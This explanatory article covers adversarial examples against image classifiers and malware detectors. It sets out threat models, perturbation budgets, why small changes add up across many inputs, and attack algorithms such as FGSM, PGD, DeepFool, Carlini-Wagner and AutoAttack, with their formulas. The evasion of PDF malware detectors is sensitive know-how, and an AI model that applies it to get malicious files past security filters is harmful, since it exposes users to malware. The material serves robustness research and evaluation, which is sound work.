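# Adversarial Examples as a Security Threat: How Attackers Use a Classifier's Most Sensitive Directions, and Why Defending Them All Is Hard

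## What is an adversarial example, and when is it a security problem?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give it the wrong label. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to see, the network labeled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

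The pattern that Goodfellow and colleagues added raised or lowered every number in the image by the same tiny amount, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. They used the network itself to work out which numbers to raise and which to lower. The pattern didn't look like a gibbon. Given the pattern alone, the network labeled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

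### Pixels, scores and budgets

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 brightness values. A colour picture needs three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, so changing the image moves the point.

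Most of the evidence on adversarial examples comes from two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take these in at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers each.

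A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The panda's percentages are scores rescaled to add up to 100%. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and to change the label, an attacker has to close it.

How fast a score changes depends on which way the point moves. The gradient lists the rate at which an output changes with each input value, and it gives the direction of fastest change for a very small step. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute it quickly, using the same procedure developers use in training. A high-sensitivity direction is one along which a small step changes the scores a lot, and the faint pattern in the panda example pointed along one.

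The gradient describes a network's sensitivity at a single point, while the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs or, in its local version, any two inputs within one neighbourhood. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a worst-case gain, the most that a network can amplify a disturbance. If the constant is small compared with the margin, no small step in any direction can change the label.

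The change added to the original image is called the perturbation, and researchers mostly measure its size in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by how well they hold up under attack, uses budgets from earlier papers. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 values may move by up to eight of the 255 steps. On ImageNet it is 4/255, roughly four times the change used in the panda example. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two norms permit different perturbations, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. Moving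 every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget could use it all on a single value and shift that value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

Croce and colleagues describe these budgets as small enough that the true label should stay the same, so a frog altered within the limit is still a frog. This is a weaker condition than being undetectable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because attacks at that setting alter images so much that even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of them. This seems a fair complaint about realism, at least for systems that run such a detector, but the classifier itself still mislabels the images.

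### What a robustness figure measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. For an image x with true label y, the attacker succeeds if some perturbation δ no larger than the budget ε makes the top-scoring class of x + δ anything other than y. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists.

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. In the tables published with Croce and colleagues' benchmark software, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% with a perturbation budget of 8/255. An ordinary ImageNet network drops from 76.52% to 0.00% with a budget of 4/255. For every test image these networks classified correctly, the attacks found a perturbation within the budget that made them misclassify it.

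Those zeros are exact, since accuracy cannot go lower. Almost any other robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound. Finding the true figure would require ruling out every perturbation within the budget, which Croce and colleagues note is intractable in general and NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in the worst case) even for single-layer networks. So evaluators attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. That count can include both images for which no harmful perturbation exists and images for which the attack failed to find one. Proof methods give a lower bound, often far below the true figure.

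A small demonstration by Croce and colleagues shows that the same model's measured robust accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly under attack, depends on the attacks used. They test a model trained to resist attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, and it labels 46 correctly before any attack. A simple attack leaves 29 correct, for a robust accuracy of 58%. A more careful attack leaves 27, and another attack on those 27 fools the model on one more, which lowers the robust accuracy to 52%.

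### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attacker. A threat model defines that attacker by what they know, what they are allowed to change, and what they want. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey and history of the field, gives a full threat model.

Attackers vary in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its trained weights. In a black-box attack, they can only send it queries, or develop the attack on other models and hope that it also works on the target. Between these extremes, an attacker may know the type of classifier and the features it uses, and train a substitute on similar data. Biggio and Roli are sceptical of claims that an attack needs no knowledge at all. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input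 and was trained on pictures of animals. An attacker who lacks even that much knowledge can fail completely. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program will have no effect on a detector that analyses only what programs do when they run.

RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, so its figures understate the robustness of systems whose attackers cannot see inside them. In other ways the figures overstate robustness, because a better attack may exist and real attackers need not stay within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. Croce and colleagues, who built RobustBench, call robustness to perturbations within these budgets necessary but not sufficient.

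What an attacker can change depends first on when they can intervene. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from, which requires different access and different defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, lists the two separately, along with privacy attacks, which extract information about a model or its data. The application also limits what an attacker can change in an evasion attack. A spammer, for example, can reword a message only so far before it no longer works as an advertisement.

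A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "gibbon", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. With only two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, there is no difference. Older security papers may use different terms. Biggio and Roli call these attacks "error-specific" and "error-generic", respectively, and use "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

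### Two discoveries, two reasons to care

Security researchers encountered the problem first. Biggio and Roli write that Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a linear spam filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Many people then hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers.

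Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, instead used the gradient to change a malicious file, within limits, and push the detector's score as far towards "legitimate" as possible. The detectors counted keywords in PDF files. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. Five to ten additions got almost any malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector's weights did nearly as well with a substitute trained on 100 files that the real detector had labelled.

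Neural networks looked much sturdier in these tests because the gradient was close to zero for most malicious files, which stalled the search. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the search towards files resembling known harmless ones, evasion became much more likely. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that non-linear PDF detectors, which they had thought robust, were vulnerable too.

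The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied what image networks respond to. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's label, and expected to see the object or its background visibly transformed. The changes they found were almost imperceptible. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none.

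These two lines of work began from different worries. One is that someone will exploit the weakness. That requires an attacker who gains from the wrong label and controls the input as much as the threat model assumes, and the attack must be worth the effort compared with cruder methods. Nobody gains much from having a panda labelled as a gibbon, but the author of a malicious PDF gains from having it labelled as safe, and controls the whole file.

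Such an attacker has less need to hide the change than the panda example suggests. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A defender can easily stop a file that barely crosses the decision boundary by shifting the detector's threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker goes as far past the boundary as the application allows. A malicious PDF has to open and do its damage, but its keyword counts and structure can look quite different from the original's, because users don't read them. Measurements of the smallest perturbation that flips a label are therefore good evidence of a model's sensitivity but rather indirect evidence of its security.

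The other worry does not involve an attacker. If a photograph still plainly shows a panda and the label changes, the network may never have learned what its developers meant by "panda". Goodfellow and colleagues drew that conclusion, comparing such classifiers to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occuring data". The argument depends on the change being invisible, because a new label would not be evidence of this fault if the perturbation made the animal look like a gibbon. Brau and colleagues likewise treat "attack" as a convenient word for the worst-case disturbance, and note that their mathematics does not require intent. They add that such a disturbance rarely arises by chance unless it is fairly large, so a network with this fault can work well for years on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

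Szegedy and colleagues found it hard to explain how their networks could do well on new images when practically every image had another close to it that looked the same but got the wrong label. They suggested that such inputs might be extremely improbable yet still lie near almost every ordinary input, much as the rational numbers are dense among the reals. They admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often these inputs occur.

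## Why does a tiny change in one direction alter the output so much?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that small changes to an image's thousands of values can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Each change can be too small to see, as long as they all push the score in the same direction. This explanation does not depend on the input being rare or strange.

### How small changes add up

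Take an image with d values and a single score whose gradient is g. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ so small that the gradient hardly changes along the way, the score changes by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes the term ε|gᵢ|. So the strongest perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient, and it raises the score by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this rule that covers other norms. Under an ℓ2 budget, for example, the strongest perturbation points along the gradient, and the score moves by ε times the gradient's length.

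Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Because the score is linear, its gradient equals these weights everywhere, so the effect of any change can be calculated exactly from them. If an attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, each change moves the score by only about 0.0003. But if the sign of every change matches the sign of its weight, the 3,072 changes together raise the score by about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 0.017.

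Perturbations with random signs and with chosen signs change every value by the same amount, so they are equally large in any norm and would look equally faint. But to change the output as much as the chosen signs do, random noise would have to land about 55 standard deviations (the square root of 3,072) from its average. This helps explain why the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested tolerated heavy random noise but failed under much smaller adversarial changes.

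A linear classifier's fragility also depends on its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a worst-sign perturbation of up to 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trained the same kind of model with a penalty on large weights, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The same attack produced an error rate of 59% on this model, though its error rate on unaltered digits was higher, at 4%. Both models are linear in the same 784 inputs, but they have different weights, which determine how much an attacker can gain from each pixel.

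### How far the rule holds in a deep network

Deep networks are not linear, so the rule could break down before the attacker has used the whole budget. Many consist largely of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear until some ReLU switches on or off, which can happen after a very short step.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how quickly the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate. They moved from each test image to the edge of the usual budget in 100 equal steps and recorded how much the gradient had changed. It hardly changed in random directions. In the gradient's direction the deviations accumulated, but the scores stayed close to the straight-line prediction. The average deviation was about the same for ImageNet as for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative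 of CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet images had almost 50 times as many values.

The developers trained these models to resist attack, which may have made them more linear than ordinary networks. Melamed and colleagues also note that many-step attacks succeed more often than one-step attacks on standard classifiers, so standard classifiers can't be entirely linear over the distances an attack covers.

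Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the rule another way, by training CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with several methods and running a many-step attack on each. The average size of a network's gradients almost determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of training method. The perturbation budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the commonly used 8/255, so the result is good evidence for very small perturbations but weaker evidence for those of the usual size.

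### From one score to all of them

A ten-class classifier has ten scores, each with its own gradient. These gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix, which for CIFAR-10 has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small perturbation gives the approximate change in all ten scores.

The singular value decomposition identifies the sensitive directions. It splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions, each with a stretch factor called its singular value. If a direction has a singular value of 5, a step of length 0.1 along it moves the list of scores by a length of 0.5. A small step along the direction with the largest singular value, called the top singular vector, moves the scores at least as far as any other step of the same ℓ2 length. That largest singular value is the local Lipschitz constant for a vanishingly small neighbourhood.

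A matrix with ten rows has at most ten non-zero singular values, so at least 3,062 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions around a CIFAR-10 image leave every score unchanged, to first order. On average, only about 0.3% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in the remaining ten directions, while an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies entirely in them.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the top singular vector of the Jacobian to attack AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. They computed the Jacobian only up to the last convolutional layer, before the layers that turn image features into class scores. For each of 50 photographs, they moved along the top singular vector until the label changed. This took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length on the order of 1,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255, or roughly 1% of the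 image's own length. Spread evenly over AlexNet's 154,587 input values, that is about two and a half brightness steps each. In one case, the label changed from "king snake" to "loggerhead turtle". They also tried 1,000 random directions per photograph, and the singular vector did better than most of them.

The largest singular value is the greatest ratio of output change to input change that a tiny step can produce. Across 500 photographs, it ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6. Longer steps changed the label even though their ratios were much smaller. When Zou and colleagues compared a million random pairs of photographs, the largest ratio they found was 0.007, about 200 times smaller than the largest ratio for tiny steps. They concluded that the high sensitivity is confined to a small region around each image, and that the most sensitive direction differs considerably between images.

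*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports similar evidence. Across 2,000 test images, adversarial perturbations aligned less with the top singular vector as their size increased, whatever the training method. The singular vector has another drawback as an attack. The attacker needs to close the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score, but the singular vector moves the outputs as far as possible overall, and part of that movement may raise the correct class's score.

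### Why sensitivity means little without the margin

A large Lipschitz constant is evidence of fragility only if it is large relative to the margin. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes every gradient entry, every singular value and the Lipschitz constant ten times larger. But the margin also grows tenfold, and the highest-scoring class stays the same for every input, so the smallest perturbation that changes the label does not change. Galloway and colleagues make the same point about linear classifiers, where multiplying the weight vector by any positive number leaves the decision boundary in place.

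What matters is their ratio. The gap between the predicted class and a rival changes at a rate given by the difference between their two gradients. To first order, the rival catches up at a distance of

(gap between the two scores) ÷ (size of the difference between the two gradients).

The size of the gradient is its ordinary length for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an ℓ∞ budget. If the linear score in the worked example is the gap between two classes, an attacker who can move it by 0.96 can close a gap of 0.5 but not a gap of 2.

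The easiest class to reach may not be the one with the second-highest score, because the gap to a lower-scoring class may close faster. Melamed and colleagues therefore built an attack that ranks the 100 highest-scoring classes by the ratio and targets the best nine. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for testing robustness, picks its targets by score alone. In two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed, the new attack succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores. Such cases are rare. On one robust ImageNet model, the new attack lowered measured robust accuracy only from 59.90% to 59.84%, though it ran about five times faster. Still, ranking by the ratio tended to place successful targets nearer the top of the list than ranking by score did, as expected if the first-order rule is roughly right.

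### Sensitivity before any training

If sensitivity comes from adding up many small terms, an untrained network should be sensitive too. Theorists have proved that several kinds of network with random weights are sensitive in this way.

In a high-dimensional space, the decision boundary of a linear classifier with a random weight vector w passes close to nearly every input. The boundary is the set of points where the score w·x is zero, and its distance from an input x is |w·x|/‖w‖. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d, so the distance to the boundary is typically about ‖x‖/√d. That is 1.8% of the input's length ‖x‖ for an input with 3,072 values, and 0.26% for an ImageNet picture with 150,528.

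In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extended this to networks with one hidden layer and a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. For inputs scaled to length √d, they prove that, with high probability, the output stays below a constant size however large d is, the gradient's length stays above a constant, and the gradient barely changes within any distance much shorter than √d. Moving against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output at a steady rate, and the output crosses zero after a step of constant length, which is about 1/√d of the input's length.

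The proof requires the number of hidden units to grow more slowly than exponentially with the input dimension d. In experiments on 100 random networks with 100 random inputs each, a single gradient step changed the output's sign every time once the input dimension and the number of hidden units were both above 50. The same happened at larger sizes in networks with up to six hidden layers.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved the result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. They also showed that a random network with at least d³ layers of suitable width gives almost the same output for every input of a given length. No step can then change the output's sign, so the result needs some limit on depth. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General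 Activations* (2022), Montanari and Wu removed the restriction on width. They did so without proving that the network is nearly linear around the input, so near-linearity may not be essential to the result.

Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in random networks of this type, but gave no method for finding them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step finds one at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x with d dimensions. Their proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a limit on how much the layers can widen, and smooth units instead of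 ReLUs.

All these theorems concern networks with random weights, drawn independently of the input under attack. An untrained network's boundary doesn't separate anything meaningful, so nothing keeps inputs far from it. Training fits the weights to the data, which could in principle widen the margins or make the function less linear. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Measurements by Melamed and colleagues suggest that some do, but the theorems prove only that networks are very sensitive before training.

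### Why larger images make it worse

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied how sensitivity grows with the number of inputs, first in networks with random weights and then in trained ones. Developers usually set a network's initial weights so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A unit with d inputs then has weights of typical size 1/√d. The absolute values of these weights add up to roughly √d, so the most that an ℓ∞ attacker can change the output also grows like √d. With 3,072 inputs, the sum is about 55, and a budget of 8/255 can move the output by about 1.7. With 150,528 inputs, the sum is about 388, and the same budget can move the output by about 12. An ordinary image produces an output of about the same size in both cases.

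Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for weights shrinking as the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d rule for a wide range of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. They assume that the weights are independent and average zero, and that half the units are inactive regardless of the weights. The proof holds only at the start of training and excludes residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers.

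Researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After training, the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient still grew roughly with the square root of the number of input values. Vulnerability grew too, while clean accuracy did not depend on picture size. Training on adversarial examples slowed this growth and, when strong enough, stopped it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about that strength.

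In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes instead of enlarging small ones. Across various network designs, including some built for robustness, adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose. Forcing a chosen wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional data or in the networks. The enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures seem to suggest that it lies in the networks, at least in that experiment, since copying pixels adds nothing to what a picture shows.

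### Directions that many images share

The perturbations described so far were each made for one image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, nearly invisible perturbations that make a network misclassify most natural images. Many also worked on other networks. An attacker can therefore prepare such a perturbation in advance, without seeing the image it will alter.

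Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations from generalised singular vectors of the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers. Using only 64 images, they produced perturbations that changed the network's prediction on more than 60% of 50,000 images.

Random networks offer a partial explanation. Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof for the two-layer ReLU model also works for a direction that is the same for every input: the sum of all the hidden units' weights, each multiplied by that unit's effect on the output. The gradient at a particular input is the same sum over only the units active there, typically about half of them, so the full sum overlaps with the gradient at almost every input.

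This is compatible with Zou and colleagues' conclusion that the most sensitive direction varies between images. Universal perturbations are typically much larger than those made for a single image, so the shared direction only has to be fairly sensitive for most images, even if each image has a much more sensitive direction of its own.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked what else the shared directions do. They looked for directions in which a class's decision boundary curves strongly on average over many images, then moved images along them and plotted the class scores. The curves had nearly the same shape from one image to the next, but were shifted up or down. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting a pattern that looked like stray gashes made the network classify birds as frogs. The more of the pattern an image contained, the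 higher its "frog" score, largely regardless of the rest of the picture.

They then kept only the components of each image along chosen directions and measured how well the networks classified what was left. The networks often retained most of their accuracy with a fairly small number of the most curved directions, but very little with the flattest ones. Adversarial perturbations from three methods, one of them universal, were concentrated in the same directions that were useful for classification. The networks were therefore vulnerable through the same features they used to classify ordinary images. Why training produces such features is a separate question, and these tests covered only convolutional networks of the time.

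If the finding holds generally, a defender can't simply delete the dangerous directions. Jetley and colleagues tried a mild version of this on AlexNet by shrinking each picture from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging it again, which discards fine detail. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 57.75% to 55.80%. Perturbations that had changed all of the original network's predictions now changed only 32.75%. Doubling the perturbations' length raised the figure to 77.25%. Making them ten times as long raised it to 97.65%, though they were still only about 2% as long as the picture, measured as vectors. An attacker who knows about the resizing can do better by computing new perturbations from the directions that survive it.

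## How does an attacker find such a direction?

An attacker with a copy of the network can compute a high-sensitivity direction from its gradients. Without a copy, the attacker has to estimate the direction from the network's outputs or use one computed from another network.

White-box attacks begin with a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

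### One step

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda example with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, y is the correct label, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. The formula applies the first-order rule for an ℓ∞ budget to the loss. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

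On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised a simple one-layer classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget is large, since it lets each pixel change by a quarter of the brightness range, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that MNIST pixels show little more than whether there is ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

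In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, but FGSM computes it only once, at the start.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes the gradient again after every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the budget and repeated the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

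The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π returns the image to the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget, it changes any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. Attackers also keep every value within the valid brightness range.

A toy classifier with two inputs and two classes shows why the repetition helps. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the two inputs, with a budget of 0.1 for each, and suppose that the correct class leads the wrong one by

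gap = 0.1 − δ₁ − 0.2δ₂ + 12δ₁δ₂.

The attacker succeeds when the gap falls below zero. With two classes, raising the loss and lowering the gap are the same thing.

At the original values, a small increase in either input shrinks the gap, so FGSM raises both by 0.1. The first-order rule predicts a gap of −0.02. But the last term, which is negligible for tiny changes, adds 0.12, so the gap ends at its original value of 0.10.

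The following example uses PGD with a step size of 0.05 and a random start at (−0.02, 0.03). A negative slope for an input means that raising that input lowers the gap.

| Position (δ₁, δ₂) | Gap | Slopes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.02, 0.03) | 0.107 | −0.64, −0.44 | raise both |
| (0.03, 0.08) | 0.083 | −0.04, +0.16 | raise δ₁, lower δ₂ |
| (0.08, 0.03) | 0.043 | −0.64, +0.76 | raise δ₁, lower δ₂; the projection cuts δ₁ from 0.13 to 0.10 |
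| (0.10, −0.02) | −0.020 | | the label has changed |

After PGD's first step, the slope for the second input changes sign, so PGD starts moving that input the other way. FGSM takes its full step using the initial slopes and ends at the wrong corner.

Real networks have far more corners, so PGD could in principle get stuck almost anywhere. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points would be, yet their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

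### The smallest perturbation that works

FGSM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size limit. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as if it were linear around the current image. They estimate the distance to each rival class's boundary with the same ratio of score gap to gradient difference that Melamed and colleagues later used to choose targets. DeepFool picks the nearest rival and takes the step that would just reach its boundary,

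r = (gap ÷ ‖w‖²) · w,

where w is the rival's gradient minus the original class's gradient. Because the network is not really linear, the step usually misses, so DeepFool recomputes everything from the new point and repeats until the label changes. It tends to land on the boundary itself, so it finally stretches the whole perturbation by 2%.

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM is better suited to the ℓ∞ norm, and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single perturbation size large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, which was larger than necessary for many of them. The slow optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about the same size as that method's (2.3% against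 2.4%) and took 1.1 seconds each instead of more than 50. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, spent much more computation to get closer to it. For a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

The first term keeps the perturbation short. In the second, the Zs are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, f is positive until class t has the highest score and zero afterwards. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ.

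The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays at the original image, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary but does little to keep the distance small. Carlini and Wagner try 20 values of c in succession to approach the smallest that works, and run up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can take any value.

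Carlini and Wagner chose f after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. With a random target class and the tanh method, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 3.47 for the score gap and 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three candidates based on probabilities failed in roughly half of the attempts. They attribute the worse results to the conversion of scores into probabilities. While the network is confident, the target's probability barely changes with the image, but near the boundary it changes sharply. The gradient of the cross-entropy candidate was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked along the whole path between them. The raw scores changed almost linearly along the same path.

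Saving an image rounds its pixel values, which can undo an attack whose perturbation is so small that it barely crosses the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the finished image and, if the attack no longer works, adjust single pixels until it does. On Inception v3, another ImageNet network from Google, they could change the label of some images by altering only the last bit of each pixel.

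### Why one attack is not a test

The toy classifier has an adversarial example within the budget, yet PGD can miss it in at least two ways.

If the step size is 0.2, twice the budget, PGD jumps from the same starting point to the corner (0.1, 0.1), then to (−0.1, −0.1), and keeps alternating between the two. The gap alternates between 0.10 and 0.34. If the step size is 0.05 but the run starts at (−0.08, 0.09), PGD moves to the corner (−0.1, 0.1) and stays there with a gap of 0.06, because every small move from that corner makes the gap larger. An evaluator who tried only these settings would record the classifier as robust on this input.

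The choice of loss can also make an attack miss adversarial examples. Multiplying every score by a large number leaves the predictions unchanged, but it pushes the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 model for which the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. PGD made no progress until they divided the scores by a constant. Without this division, a cross-entropy attack left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while a set of different attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

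That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning. Its first part, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, to explore, and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point.

The second part is Auto-PGD with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes:

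−(z_y − z_t) ÷ (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)).

The numerator contains the gap between the scores of the correct class y and the target class t, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the ratio, so a defender can't hide the gradient by rescaling them.

The third part, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), searches for a minimum perturbation by repeated linear approximation, much as DeepFool does, and tries the same nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four parts fail on it.

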